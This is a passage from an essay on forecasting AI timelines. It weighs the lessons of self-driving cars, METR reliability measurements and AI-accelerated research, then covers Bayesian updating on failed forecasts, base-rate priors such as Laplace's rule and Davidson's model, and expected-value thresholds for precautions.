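In his interview with Patel, Karpathy said that there is almost no limit to how bad a software failure can be. A mistake in production code, for example, could leak the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people. Patel had begun with the usual argument that software tolerates more mistakes than driving, because a human driver makes one only every seven years or so and few people would demand that of a programmer. He then conceded that an AI writing code without pause would do seven years' worth of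 work much faster, so even a very low error rate could mean frequent accidents.

This reply works for some software. A company can try new code on test data, release it to a few users and withdraw it if something goes wrong, but none of this will recover leaked data. Karpathy exempted "vibe coding", in which people let an AI write programs without checking them closely because little depends on the result. Much of the code in AI research also has low stakes, because it runs experiments inside the company that someone can repeat if the code fails. A hidden error that makes the result false is worse, since it can waste weeks of work, though without harming anyone.

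### Bigger computers, general training and cheap copies

Other differences between cars and office work concern the technology itself. Patel put several of them to Karpathy, whose answers ranged from agreement to doubt:

| Difference from driving | Karpathy's answer |
|---|---|
| Models for office work can be far larger, because they run in data centres and have more time to respond | Roughly right, though serving millions of users will also demand speed |
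| Language models already have much of the perception and common sense that cars had to acquire | Doubtful, because the models still have many gaps |
| Another copy of a model costs far less than another car | Right, but law, insurance and public resistance will still slow its use |

The limit on the size of a car's computer probably matters least. It seems to have caused little of the cars' delay, so removing it is only a modest reason for optimism about other work.

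General training could matter much more. Human drivers easily understand a person waving traffic around an accident, but engineers spent years getting cars to cope with such scenes. Patel suggested that today's models understand them without special training, so putting AI into a new line of work would be like taking a working robotaxi to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy agreed that language models are more general than driving software, and thought a special-purpose system might be harder to build in some ways. But he did not agree that language models generalise well enough for Patel's comparison to hold.

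Karpathy's clearest concession to Patel was about copying. He said that bits are "a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world". Having to map, test and equip one place after another slowed Waymo's spread, but a software company can skip most of that work. Karpathy expects the software company to meet other obstacles, and he asked what the equivalent would be of the protesters who immobilise robotaxis by putting traffic cones on them. He also expects AI products to have their own version of the remote staff who help stuck cars.

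### What reliability measurements showed in 2026

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model's horizon at success rates of 50% and 80%. The gap between the two gives a rough estimate of how much harder it is to reach an extra nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99%. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had an 80% horizon of about four hours on the chart that Naam reproduces. METR put the model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more.

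METR fits a curve on which the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. If the 50% horizon was exactly 16 hours, the 50% and 80% points fit a simple rule in which the odds equal 16 divided by the task's length in hours. A 16-hour task then has odds of 1 to 1, or 50%, and a four-hour task has odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. By the same rule, the model would reach 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes and 99.9% only on tasks of about one minute, with each extra nine making the horizon about ten times shorter.

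If horizons double every four months, they grow tenfold in a little over 13 months, so each additional nine of reliability would take that long. Karpathy's account of Tesla implies a slower pace of 20 to 30 months per nine. Going from 80% to 99.9% on four-hour tasks would take about eight doublings, or 32 months. That delay would make a forecast of unsupervised AI badly wrong if it relied on the 50% horizon, but it is far shorter than the decades Brooks inferred from cars.

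The estimate depends on a curve that nobody has tested at such high success rates. If the model's true 50% horizon was longer than 16 hours, each additional nine of reliability would take longer than 13 months. A few faulty tasks in a test suite can hide the difference between 99% and 99.9% success.

METR's figures have become less certain as models have improved. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. It also warned that results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis because models were completing most of its tasks, and it considered any horizon above 16 hours unreliable on those tasks. The trend is also based on a selection of models. When METR moved to its current tasks in January, METR (2026) estimated new horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured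 before, partly because some were no longer available.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next round of results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new tests include much longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can complete now doubles every 3.6 months. This account is third-hand, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

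The models did badly on the parts of the new tests that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies have made their models better at coding and mathematics by training them on problems whose answers a computer can check. This method is harder to apply when success is vaguely defined or takes months to confirm.

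This weakness differs from the one that delayed cars. A robotaxi in 2018 did the right thing nearly all the time and had to stop failing in rare cases, whereas a model that never designs a useful evaluation hasn't reached even 90% reliability. Driving therefore doesn't show how long this problem will take to solve. The delay could be shorter than it was for cars, if better training methods are found, or much longer.

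### Real tasks inside AI companies

Benchmarks also leave out many of the complications of ordinary work, and figures that Naam collected from OpenAI and Google suggest how much this matters. The longest real research tasks that AI completed 80% of the time took about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Horizons projected from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

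Forecasters had expected some of this gap. METR measures a task by how long it takes a generally skilled programmer, and someone who already knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. Even divided by ten, the benchmark horizons are three to four times too long.

If real horizons grew as fast as benchmark horizons, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 20 months. If Naam is right that real horizons grow much more slowly, the delay keeps getting longer. His evidence covers only a few months, and researchers may give the models harder problems as the models improve, which would hold down the success rate on tasks of any given length. Still, these are the best public figures on the work that matters most for short timelines, and they support the sceptics' view. They also suggest that the gap Christiano noticed in self-driving cars exists in AI research too.

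In OpenAI's own account of its research, reported by Help Net Security in September, human staff also had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. Waymo's cars in California needed help about four times per 100 rides, so OpenAI's agents depended on people much more. But waiting for help does less harm in their work. A robotaxi that stops to wait for help may block a street, while an agent that works for three hours and then asks a question has probably still saved its user time. AI can therefore become very useful in an office long before it can work without supervision, so its usefulness there is poor evidence that supervision will soon end.

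### Whether AI can speed up its own development

Self-driving cars collected data for their engineers but did not write the next version of their software. AI models now write much of the code used to build their successors. If this permanently doubled the pace of research, obstacles that would otherwise take ten years to overcome would take five.

Anthropic's threshold for this kind of acceleration is AI speeding up research enough to make two years of progress in one. The company's August 2026 risk report concluded that its models had not reached it, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement). METR then examined that conclusion from inside the company. By its best estimate, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and AI accounted for about 80% of the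 acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for the increase as 1.3 to 3 times. According to Zvi, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the threshold had already been crossed.

Nobody knows yet whether the faster pace will last. METR said progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. METR is confident that growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. But the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam summarises, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it.

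Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant and that it contributes little on its own, though Infobae reports signs that this will soon change. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and was not confident of this.

Karpathy thinks engineers have always used computers to build better computers. In his conversation with Patel, a year before METR's report, he described AI coding tools as a continuation of search engines and programs that complete a line of code, and expected no break in the trend. A lasting doubling would be hard to reconcile with his view, but so far the evidence for such a doubling comes from one year at one company. That evidence is enough to make AI research a special case among the kinds of work people compare with driving, but it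 doesn't show how much faster AI research will overcome its obstacles than self-driving cars will.

### Why new technology takes decades to spread

Even a machine that works may take a long time to change anything. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, argues that people make bad forecasts because they confuse four processes that run at different speeds:

| Process | Typical length | One of Brooks's examples |
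|---|---|---|
| Turning a research idea into a solid laboratory demonstration | 10–20 years, sometimes far longer | Neural networks, from the first model in 1943 to success in labelling images in 2012 |
| Hype | Short | Advertisements for AI agents, which covered San Francisco's buses within about a year |
| Deployment at scale | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Linux, begun in 1991 and adopted by Microsoft in 2012 |
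| Reshaping the economy | More than 50 years of use at scale | Electricity in homes, shipping containers |

Self-driving cars are his example of slow hardware. In 1987 he attended a talk that showed a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich, and almost 40 years later robotaxis are still a tiny share of the cars in San Francisco.

When a reader suggested that these periods were getting shorter, perhaps from 20–50 years to 10, Brooks replied that people had believed "this time is different" in every one of his examples. He may be right, but he chose the examples, and a list of slow technologies doesn't show how many fast ones there were. AI companies' revenue is already a partial exception, since it passed $100 billion a year less than four years after ChatGPT's release. But large sales don't show that AI has reshaped the economy, so his last and longest period remains untested.

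In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more carefully for a similar conclusion. They distinguish four stages: progress in AI methods, the building of useful products, adoption by users, and the slower spread of new ways of working through the economy. Different things limit the speed of each stage. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs arranged around steam engines. Where mistakes are dangerous, developers also have to move gradually from low-stakes to high-stakes uses, as they did with self-driving cars. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to unfold over decades even if it keeps improving quickly.

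In software development, the gains from AI have shrunk from one stage to the next. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Writing code was only one of the limits on programmers, because someone still has to decide what to build, review it and persuade people to use it.

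### When slow adoption matters to a forecast of capability

Suppose one forecaster predicts that AI will be able to do a programmer's job by 2029, and another predicts that half of all programmers will have lost their jobs by 2031. If companies are slow to change, the second forecast will probably be wrong, but the first may still be correct. Sceptics often cite the record of slow adoption against both forecasts.

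*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* is easy to misuse as an argument against a forecast that one company will automate its own research. The essay's estimate of 0.4% is for AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, in use on a large scale, with cheap robots for the physical part. It multiplies the probabilities of ten requirements, including enough chips and power and no major disruption from war or regulation. But it gives a 60% probability to the first requirement, that researchers will invent the necessary algorithms by 2043. It also accepts that AI as intelligent as a human might exist by then and be too expensive to meet its definition.

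In some cases adoption and capability cannot be separated:

- The definition may include use or cost. Anyone forecasting an automated coder, for example, has to predict when an AI company would be willing to rely on one.
- Developers may find some failures only after release. Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones led to a recall only after months of public service, and an AI product that few people use will reveal its rare faults slowly.
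- Sales help to pay for the next generation of models. If customers hold back for long enough, companies will have less to spend on computing power, and progress in capability will slow as well.

AI companies can use a new model on the day they finish training it, without waiting for regulators or for customers to reorganise. The long delays in Brooks's table are therefore weak evidence against a forecast of automated AI research, even if they apply to nearly every other industry.

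Patel thinks very capable AI could avoid the usual delays in other work too. He told Karpathy that billions of AI workers might join the economy as skilled immigrants do, by finding jobs or starting companies without anyone redesigning the economy first. Karpathy replied that computers had been replacing human labour for decades while the economy kept growing at about 2% a year. He said Patel was assuming a sudden jump, and that he knew of no precedent for one. Patel pointed to the Industrial Revolution, when growth rose from about 0.2% to 2% a year. Their disagreement is partly about capability, because AI will spread slowly if it still needs a person to fit it into each workplace, but could spread much faster than any technology on Brooks's list if it doesn't.

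### Which kinds of work resemble driving

How well the driving record applies to other AI work depends on what happens when the AI makes a mistake, who can detect the mistake, and how many people have to change their behaviour before the AI is useful.

| Kind of work | What it shares with driving | Weight of the driving record |
|---|---|---|
| Operating vehicles, surgical robots or power networks | Fast decisions and mistakes that nobody can undo | Strong |
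| Releasing software that handles private data, without human review | Rare failures do great harm, though developers can test first | Moderate |
| Programming and data analysis with good tests | Little, because retries are cheap | Weak |
| Mathematics with proofs that a computer can check | Almost nothing | Very weak |
| Choosing research directions and running long projects | A gap between impressive tests and useful work | Weak |
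| Replacing a whole occupation across the economy | Regulation, liability and public trust | Strong for the speed of adoption |

Many jobs fall into several rows. A hospital could use AI to summarise records within months, while a robot that operates on patients would face nearly everything that slowed Waymo. A bank might let AI write a report that an analyst reads before anyone acts on it, but wait years before letting it move customers' money unsupervised.

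AI research involves programming, which has little in common with driving, and choosing what to study, whose main difficulty differs from that of driving. A sceptic who doubts that AI companies will automate their research in 2027 or 2028 has better evidence than Musk's missed dates. AI fails at real tasks at OpenAI and Google much sooner than benchmarks suggest, and METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that AI designed. Both findings could change with the next generation of models. The sceptic would then have to revise her forecast, which she would never have to do if she relied on the history of self-driving cars.

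## How much past misses should lower a forecast, and when it is still high enough to act on

A missed forecast is evidence about the forecaster, and simple arithmetic shows how much it should lower the probability we take from their next forecast. One miss usually lowers it less than sceptics suggest, but many independent misses can lower it a lot. Someone who stops trusting a forecaster still needs another estimate, which may be high enough to justify some precautions but not others.

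### What one miss should change

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a forecaster is equally likely to be calibrated or overconfident. Events to which she gives a 60% chance happen 60% of the time if she is calibrated, but only 20% of the time if she is overconfident. She gives an event a 60% chance, and it doesn't happen.

Of 100 such forecasters, 50 would be calibrated and 50 overconfident. Twenty of the calibrated ones would miss (40% of 50), and so would 40 of the overconfident ones (80% of 50). Only 20 of the 60 who missed are calibrated, so the chance that this forecaster is calibrated falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Statisticians call this way of revising a probability Bayesian updating.

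She now says there is a 30% chance of human-level AI within five years. Suppose such a claim means 30% from a calibrated forecaster and 10% from an overconfident one. Before her miss, a listener would have averaged the two and arrived at 20%. Afterwards, the estimate is

(1/3 × 30%) + (2/3 × 10%) ≈ 17%.

The forecaster's miss lowers the estimate by about three percentage points. Each further independent miss halves the odds that she is calibrated, so after four misses the odds are 1 to 16 and the estimate is about 11%.

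| Her record on 60% forecasts | Chance that she is calibrated | What her 30% is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 1/2 | 20% |
| One hit | 3/4 | 25% |
| One miss | 1/3 | 17% |
| One hit and one miss | 3/5 | 22% |
| Four independent misses | 1/17 | 11% |

A correct forecast made at 60% confidence should raise our trust in a forecaster more than a wrong one lowers it, because even a calibrated forecaster gets four in ten such forecasts wrong, while an overconfident one seldom gets them right.

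The estimate can't fall below 10%, however many forecasts she gets wrong, because in this example even an overconfident forecaster is right 10% of the time when she gives something a 30% chance. A sceptic could argue for a lower minimum. But if her claims were unrelated to what happens, the listener should ignore them and return to the probability he would have given without them, which he can't work out from her misses.

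Misses also have to be independent to count separately. Paul Christiano's dozen or so lost bets all depended on whether robotaxis would reach ten cities in time, so they count as one miss. Counting them as 12 would lower the estimate in the example almost to the floor, when it should be 17%. The 18 failed predictions on Rodney Brooks's chart of executives' promises should also count as fewer than 18, because many failed for the same reasons.

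A miss should lower our trust in a forecaster more when she was more confident. Suppose she gave an event a 95% chance, and that events to which overconfident forecasters give 95% happen 60% of the time. An overconfident forecaster would then be eight times as likely to miss as a calibrated one (40% against 5%). If the chance that she is calibrated was 1/2 before the miss, it would be 1/9 afterward. Elon Musk attached no probabilities to his promises about cars, so anyone doing this calculation for him has to guess how confident he was.

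Christiano did a similar exercise informally in 2023. He thought that with more experience he would have given the ten cities a 30–40% chance instead of 60%, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. He decided to trust sceptical starting assumptions somewhat more, but called this a fairly small change. He still gave a 30% chance that by July 2033 AI would be as useful to the economy as cheap simulations of human experts. Although he was judging himself, his correction was a sensible size for one miss.

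### What makes the reduction larger or smaller

In the example, the same person made both forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland did not make Musk's promises about cars, so those failures bear on their forecasts only by showing how common overconfidence is. Suppose a listener thinks calibrated forecasters are equally likely to make up three-quarters or one-quarter of the profession. If a stranger misses a 60% forecast, the listener's expected share of calibrated forecasters falls from 50% to about 46%, and his estimate of the chance that another forecaster's 30% claim comes true falls from 20% to about 19%. That drop is a quarter of what the second forecaster's own miss would have caused. A listener who believes technology forecasters mostly share the same bias should lower the estimate further, by up to the full three points if they all share that bias.

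How much a past miss should lower a forecast also depends on what the miss was about. A failed forecast about robotaxis is better evidence about other machines that work in traffic than about software that people can test before using it.

Incentives also affect how much we can learn from a missed forecast. An executive who is raising money may promise a product within two years whatever he privately believes. If so, the promise never carried much information, and its failure reveals little about forecasters who have nothing to sell, though it is a good reason to ignore his next promise. Independent forecasters may have other motives for naming an early date, such as winning attention or prompting governments to act, so their forecasts deserve some discount too.

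Correcting for overconfidence can make an early date more likely. Someone who is nearly certain that human-level AI will arrive between 2045 and 2055 gives it almost no chance before 2035. If her past ranges have been too narrow, she should widen this one in both directions, which raises her probability of an early arrival. For Kokotajlo, whose median for the automated coder in August was November 2027, the same correction mostly shifts probability to later dates, because hardly any earlier ones remained. Christiano said his AI forecasts had missed about as often in one direction as in the other, and that kind of record is more a reason to widen ranges than to move dates later.

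A forecaster's record matters less when there is direct evidence. If a neighbour who is often wrong about the weather says it is raining, you can look out of the window. METR's measurements of how fast Anthropic is improving its models serve the same purpose only partly, because outsiders can't check most of the evidence. Even a perfect measurement of the current pace wouldn't show when AI will match human experts. Forecasters have to extrapolate from the pace to a date, so their records on similar extrapolations still matter.

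### Which past cases to compare with

A sceptic can use a base rate instead of judging individual forecasters. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, the essayist Freddie deBoer uses about the broadest reference class there is. He says the best bet anyone can make is that tomorrow will be more or less like today. That bet is hard to beat for a single day, but AI timelines cover years. Even if the world changed dramatically on one day in every ten years, deBoer's bet would win on 99.97% of days.

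Short AI timelines have something in common with several narrower classes of forecast, whose track records differ. Some sceptics group the intelligence explosion with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have failed for centuries. Executives' promises about self-driving cars also mostly failed. But more than a third of the shorter-range forecasts in the study by Fye and colleagues succeeded, and recent forecasts of AI benchmark results have more often been too low than too high.

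Freitas Groff (2023) used reference classes to estimate the chance that AGI will cause human extinction by 2070. His answers ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted and combined the classes. His starting estimates for the share of humanity's current resources that AGI would come to control ranged from 5% to 60%. He wasn't estimating when AGI will arrive, but forecasts of that date also depend on how reference classes are chosen and used.

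*Multitudinous outside views* uses the survival of dictators to explain why no choice of reference class is neutral. A forecaster could look at all dictators, dictators of small countries, or dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Muammar Gaddafi died after giving up his nuclear programme. The last class has only one member. Choosing any of these classes relies on a theory about what keeps dictators alive and in power, so a base rate can't replace a theory.

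Taking an "outside view" means judging a case by what happened in similar cases instead of by its own details. Kokotajlo had once urged people to do this far more often, after reading research on good forecasters. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, he objects that people use the term for too many methods, including loose analogies, when the best evidence supports the strict method of counting outcomes in a well-matched set. He also rejects the claim that people must take an outside view of AGI's arrival because nobody has seen one. He thinks this is backwards, since the method would work much better if there had been many arrivals to count.

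A builder who has fitted 50 kitchens can estimate the next one from the average, because that job belongs to the same set. Critics of looser comparisons propose a test: if the new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from each other, the old cases provide an analogy rather than a base rate. Human-level AI probably fails this test when compared with robotaxis, fusion and the hyperloop. An analogy can still be a good argument if it identifies a shared cause of delay, but it doesn't justify a precise percentage.

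Sceptics can fairly reply that reasoning from the details has a poor record too. Herbert Simon and I. J. Good knew the details of AI as well as anyone at the time, and their forecasts were wrong by decades. The best anyone can do is try several reference classes, state the probability each implies, and explain how much weight each deserves.

### Seventy years without success

Even without relying on any forecaster, we know that researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since the Dartmouth conference in 1956 without success. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession turns this fact into a probability. Laplace used it to calculate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only the number of times it has risen before.

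Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assume that at the start every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2), as if there had been two extra trials, one of them successful. The chance that it fails is therefore (n + 1)/(n + 2). To find the chance of failing for another m years, multiply the yearly chances together:

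(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

Everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of success within m years:

m/(n + m + 1).

After 70 years of failure since 1956, Laplace's rule of succession, with each year counted as one trial, gives a 10/81 chance, or about 12%, of human-level AI within the next ten years. In 1966, after ten years of failure, the same rule would have given 10/21, or 48%. The 60 years since then have cut the ten-year probability by about three-quarters, but it is still far from negligible.

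The rule is much too optimistic about the early years. It implies that in 1956 the chance of success was 50% within one year and 91% within ten. Counting each month as a trial, instead of each year, raises the ten-year chance to 99%. The choice hardly matters now, since monthly trials give 12.5%, close to the yearly figure, but the unreasonable starting point still makes today's estimate too high.

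### Davidson's more cautious estimate

Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, keeps Laplace's approach but starts from a different prior (the probability someone holds before considering a particular body of evidence). Davidson defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. He deliberately ignores what AI can already do, and asks what someone would believe if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had yet built AGI.

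The forecaster first chooses the chance of success in the first year of research, based on comparable projects. If that chance is 1/N, then in the simplest version of the model the chance of success within m years, after n years of failure, is

m/(N + n + m − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Davidson used four comparisons to find a better value:

| Comparison | Implied chance in the first year | How informative he found it |
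|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 on a cautious view, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
| Inventions that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Other powerful technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

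For the most informative comparison, he listed 11 scientific and technological advances that took a median of 75 years. Because all 11 succeeded, he lowered his cautious figure to allow for projects that failed. He considered all four arguments fairly weak and settled on 1/300, with a plausible range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. His central estimate gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

In this model, past failure only slightly lowers the forecast of someone who never expected quick success. With a first-year chance of 1/300, 70 years of failure reduce the chance of success in the next year to 1/370. Under Laplace's rule, the same 70 years reduce it from 1/2 to 1/72. Davidson concludes that anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% must be relying mainly on a belief that AGI was always likely to take hundreds or thousands of years.

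In a similar way, early optimism can lower today's probability. In a discussion of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a reader was tempted to use Laplace's rule, and Davidson accepted that the optimism before the Dartmouth conference was some reason to start with a higher probability. But he described someone who began with a 20% belief that AGI was impossible and an 80% belief in Laplace's rule. By 2020 she would have been over 90% sure that AGI was impossible, because the rule had made AGI very likely by then and it had not arrived. She would have given AGI by 2036 less than a 2% chance. If she had used a first-year chance of 1/100 instead of Laplace's rule, she would have given it about 6%.

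### Counting years, researchers or computing power

One objection to all these figures is that they give 1957, when very few people worked on AI, the same weight as 2026. Davidson therefore tried two other definitions of a trial: a 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have done, and a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop an AI system. Under the second definition, a tenfold increase in computing power amounts to about 231 trials, whether it takes one year or 20. Both quantities were growing quickly when he wrote, so these definitions put many trials in the years before 2036.

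| What counts as a trial | Low estimate for AGI by 2036 | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 13% | 22% |

Davidson combined versions like these, allowed some probability that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other choices he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036. In Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), the same model gives about 6% before 2030 and a median date after 2100. Davidson calculated the 8% assuming only that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020. He said the chance by 2036 would fall to about 4% if nobody had built it by the end of 2028, so on his assumptions the figure for late 2026 is between the two.

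His assumptions about spending are out of date. His conservative case assumed that the most expensive training run by 2036 would use $100 million of computing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than that. But faster growth in spending doesn't simply raise the probability, because it also means that more trials have already failed.

The start date is also open to dispute. Davidson used 1956 for most of his calculations, but he also considered 2000, when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable. With a first-year chance of 1/300, starting in 2000 raises the chance by 2036 only from 4.2% to 4.8%, but with 1/50 the chance rises from 12% to 19%. Someone could also start in 5000 BC, arguing that people have been trying to automate work since then. That would cut the probability to about 0.2% if an ancient year counted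 as much as a modern one. If years are weighted by how fast technology was improving, the chance at 1/300 is about 3%.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the method useless because a "first trial" at building AGI has no clear meaning or sensible probability. A first-trial probability of 1/300 is indeed hard to judge directly, but it is equivalent to a 25% chance of success within the first 100 years, which people can compare with the history of other technologies. A better objection is that Davidson chose his range in 2021, knowing that AGI hadn't arrived, which he admitted might have made him too conservative.

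The model's biggest limitation is that it leaves out how close AI is to human ability, which some people consider the most important evidence. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term figures too high, because AI was still so limited. By late 2026 the omission probably makes them too low. Someone who starts from 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, should move to 20% if the evidence is almost five times as likely if human-level AI is near as if it isn't. Moving to 50% requires evidence that is 19 times as likely. Two people who both find recent progress impressive can therefore end up as far apart as Ege Erdil and Kokotajlo just because they disagree about how surprising that progress would be if human-level AI were still distant.

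### The coffee argument

Some sceptics argue from a single example rather than a record. *The doomers were right*, by algon33, reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, compared fears about AI to past fears about coffee, and that the writer Daniel Jeffries defended the comparison. In a 2024 essay, Scott Alexander called this the "coffeepocalypse" argument: people once worried about coffee and nothing terrible happened, so nothing terrible will happen with AI. His essay is about whether AI is dangerous, not when it will arrive, but "people were wrong about self-driving cars, so they are wrong about AI" has the same structure.

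Alexander first replies that people have also worried about things that did happen. He then looks for a better version of the argument. It might rest on a rule that most technologies turn out to be safe, but people also cite overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. It might instead rest on the fact that the world has never ended, but many of the failed warnings were only about mass death, which wars and plagues have caused many times.

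The example might also be meant to show that confident people can be wrong. It does, but that refutes only people who claim to be completely certain, and few do. Or it might be meant to remind listeners of many other false alarms. Alexander objects that they should then also remember tobacco and leaded petrol, which people worried about too little. The reminder supports the sceptic only if false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and people who use the argument rarely try to show that.

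He also considers whether the coffee story could be one small piece of evidence among many, and compares it with the claim that Russia will win a war because it has good tanks. If someone studied a random aspect of the war and found Russia ahead, that would be slight evidence that Russia would win. If they had searched for an aspect on which Russia was ahead, it would be almost no evidence, since any serious army is ahead on something. The coffee story is like the second case, because everyone already knew that some past fears had been groundless.

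Alexander admits that he once liked an argument with the same flaw. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had cited Ernest Rutherford's mistaken dismissal of atomic energy as a warning to people who think superintelligence is impossible, but a single wrong forecast proves little, whether it came from a sceptic or an alarmist.

A sceptic's best reply gives many failed predictions and a reason why they failed. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists predictions that nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation or global warming would destroy civilisation, and treats fear of AI as the latest in the series. Some of these predictions had expert support. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and the toll was far lower. Cases like his suggest that a detailed argument from a qualified person can make a catastrophe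 seem much more likely than it is. If that person also gains money or attention from the warning, listeners have good reason to demand evidence that doesn't depend on the person's word. These are reasons to lower a forecast's probability, but not to near zero.

Even a long list of failed warnings is weak evidence when the warnings are about the end of civilisation. If one had come true, nobody would be around to publish the list, so every published list contains only warnings that failed. Lists of warnings about famines or failed products are more informative, because plenty of people survive those events to record them. Some warnings also look false because people acted on them. In 1987, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and most of the damage they had feared didn't happen.

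Critics can also wrongly count warnings as failed predictions. Alexander gives the example of a man who takes ever larger doses of a drug. A friend warns him each time that the dose might not be safe, and after several harmless doses the man decides that the friend is a fraud. The next dose kills him. Similarly, if someone gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving in each of five years, her forecasts imply a 59% chance that it won't arrive in that time, so she should expect not to see it. Its absence would be much stronger evidence against someone who gave it a 90% chance each year.

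### When a probability is high enough to act on

A precaution is worth taking when the probability of the event, multiplied by the loss that the precaution would prevent, is greater than its cost:

p × L > C.

The precaution is therefore justified only if the probability is at least C/L. L is the part of the loss that the precaution would prevent, so a precaution that would prevent none of the loss is never worth taking, however great the danger.

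As an invented example, suppose a government could spend $100 million over five years on a team that inspects AI companies and prepares emergency plans, and that the team's work would prevent $10 billion in losses if human-level AI arrived in that time. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of arrival is above 1%, which is $100 million divided by $10 billion. In the first example, the forecast is still 11% after four misses, so the expected savings are $1.1 billion. Davidson's 4% is also above the threshold. Whether the first forecaster's record justifies 20% or 11% makes no difference to this decision.

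Suppose that restricting the development of the most advanced AI would cost $300 billion in lost benefits and prevent $2 trillion in losses. The threshold is 15%. Someone who trusts the forecaster enough to put the probability at 20% should support the restriction, because its expected benefit is $400 billion. After one miss, the expected benefit falls to about $333 billion, and the restriction is barely worthwhile. After four misses, it falls to about $224 billion, which is less than the restriction would cost.

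| Precaution | Cost | Loss prevented | Threshold | At 20% | At 17% | At 11% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections and emergency plans | $100 million | $10 billion | 1% | Worthwhile | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| Restricting advanced AI | $300 billion | $2 trillion | 15% | Worthwhile | Just worthwhile | Not worthwhile |

The forecaster's record therefore matters most for expensive precautions. The rule also implies that many sensible precautions will prove unnecessary. If a government restricted AI every time the probability reached 17%, the feared event would not happen about five times in six. These apparent false alarms wouldn't show that the policy was a mistake.

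The rule becomes unreliable when the possible loss is enormous. If L is the whole future of humanity, even a one-in-a-billion chance could seem to justify almost any expense. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary mugger who gets a wallet by promising an astronomical reward. Freitas Groff argues that the risks from AGI are not a Pascal's mugging, because ordinary historical comparisons give them probabilities that are far from tiny. He adds that most of those comparisons don't support a chance of extinction above one half.

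Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to using such a rule for AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that estimates of catastrophic risk from AI rest on neither a good set of past cases nor a precise model, so policymakers shouldn't base decisions on them. They prefer policies that would help in a wide range of futures. The spread in Freitas Groff's results supports their doubts about precise numbers. But a government that refuses to estimate a probability still has to decide whether to act, and when the threshold is 1%, even a very rough estimate may be enough to decide.

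### The costs of false alarms and of being unprepared

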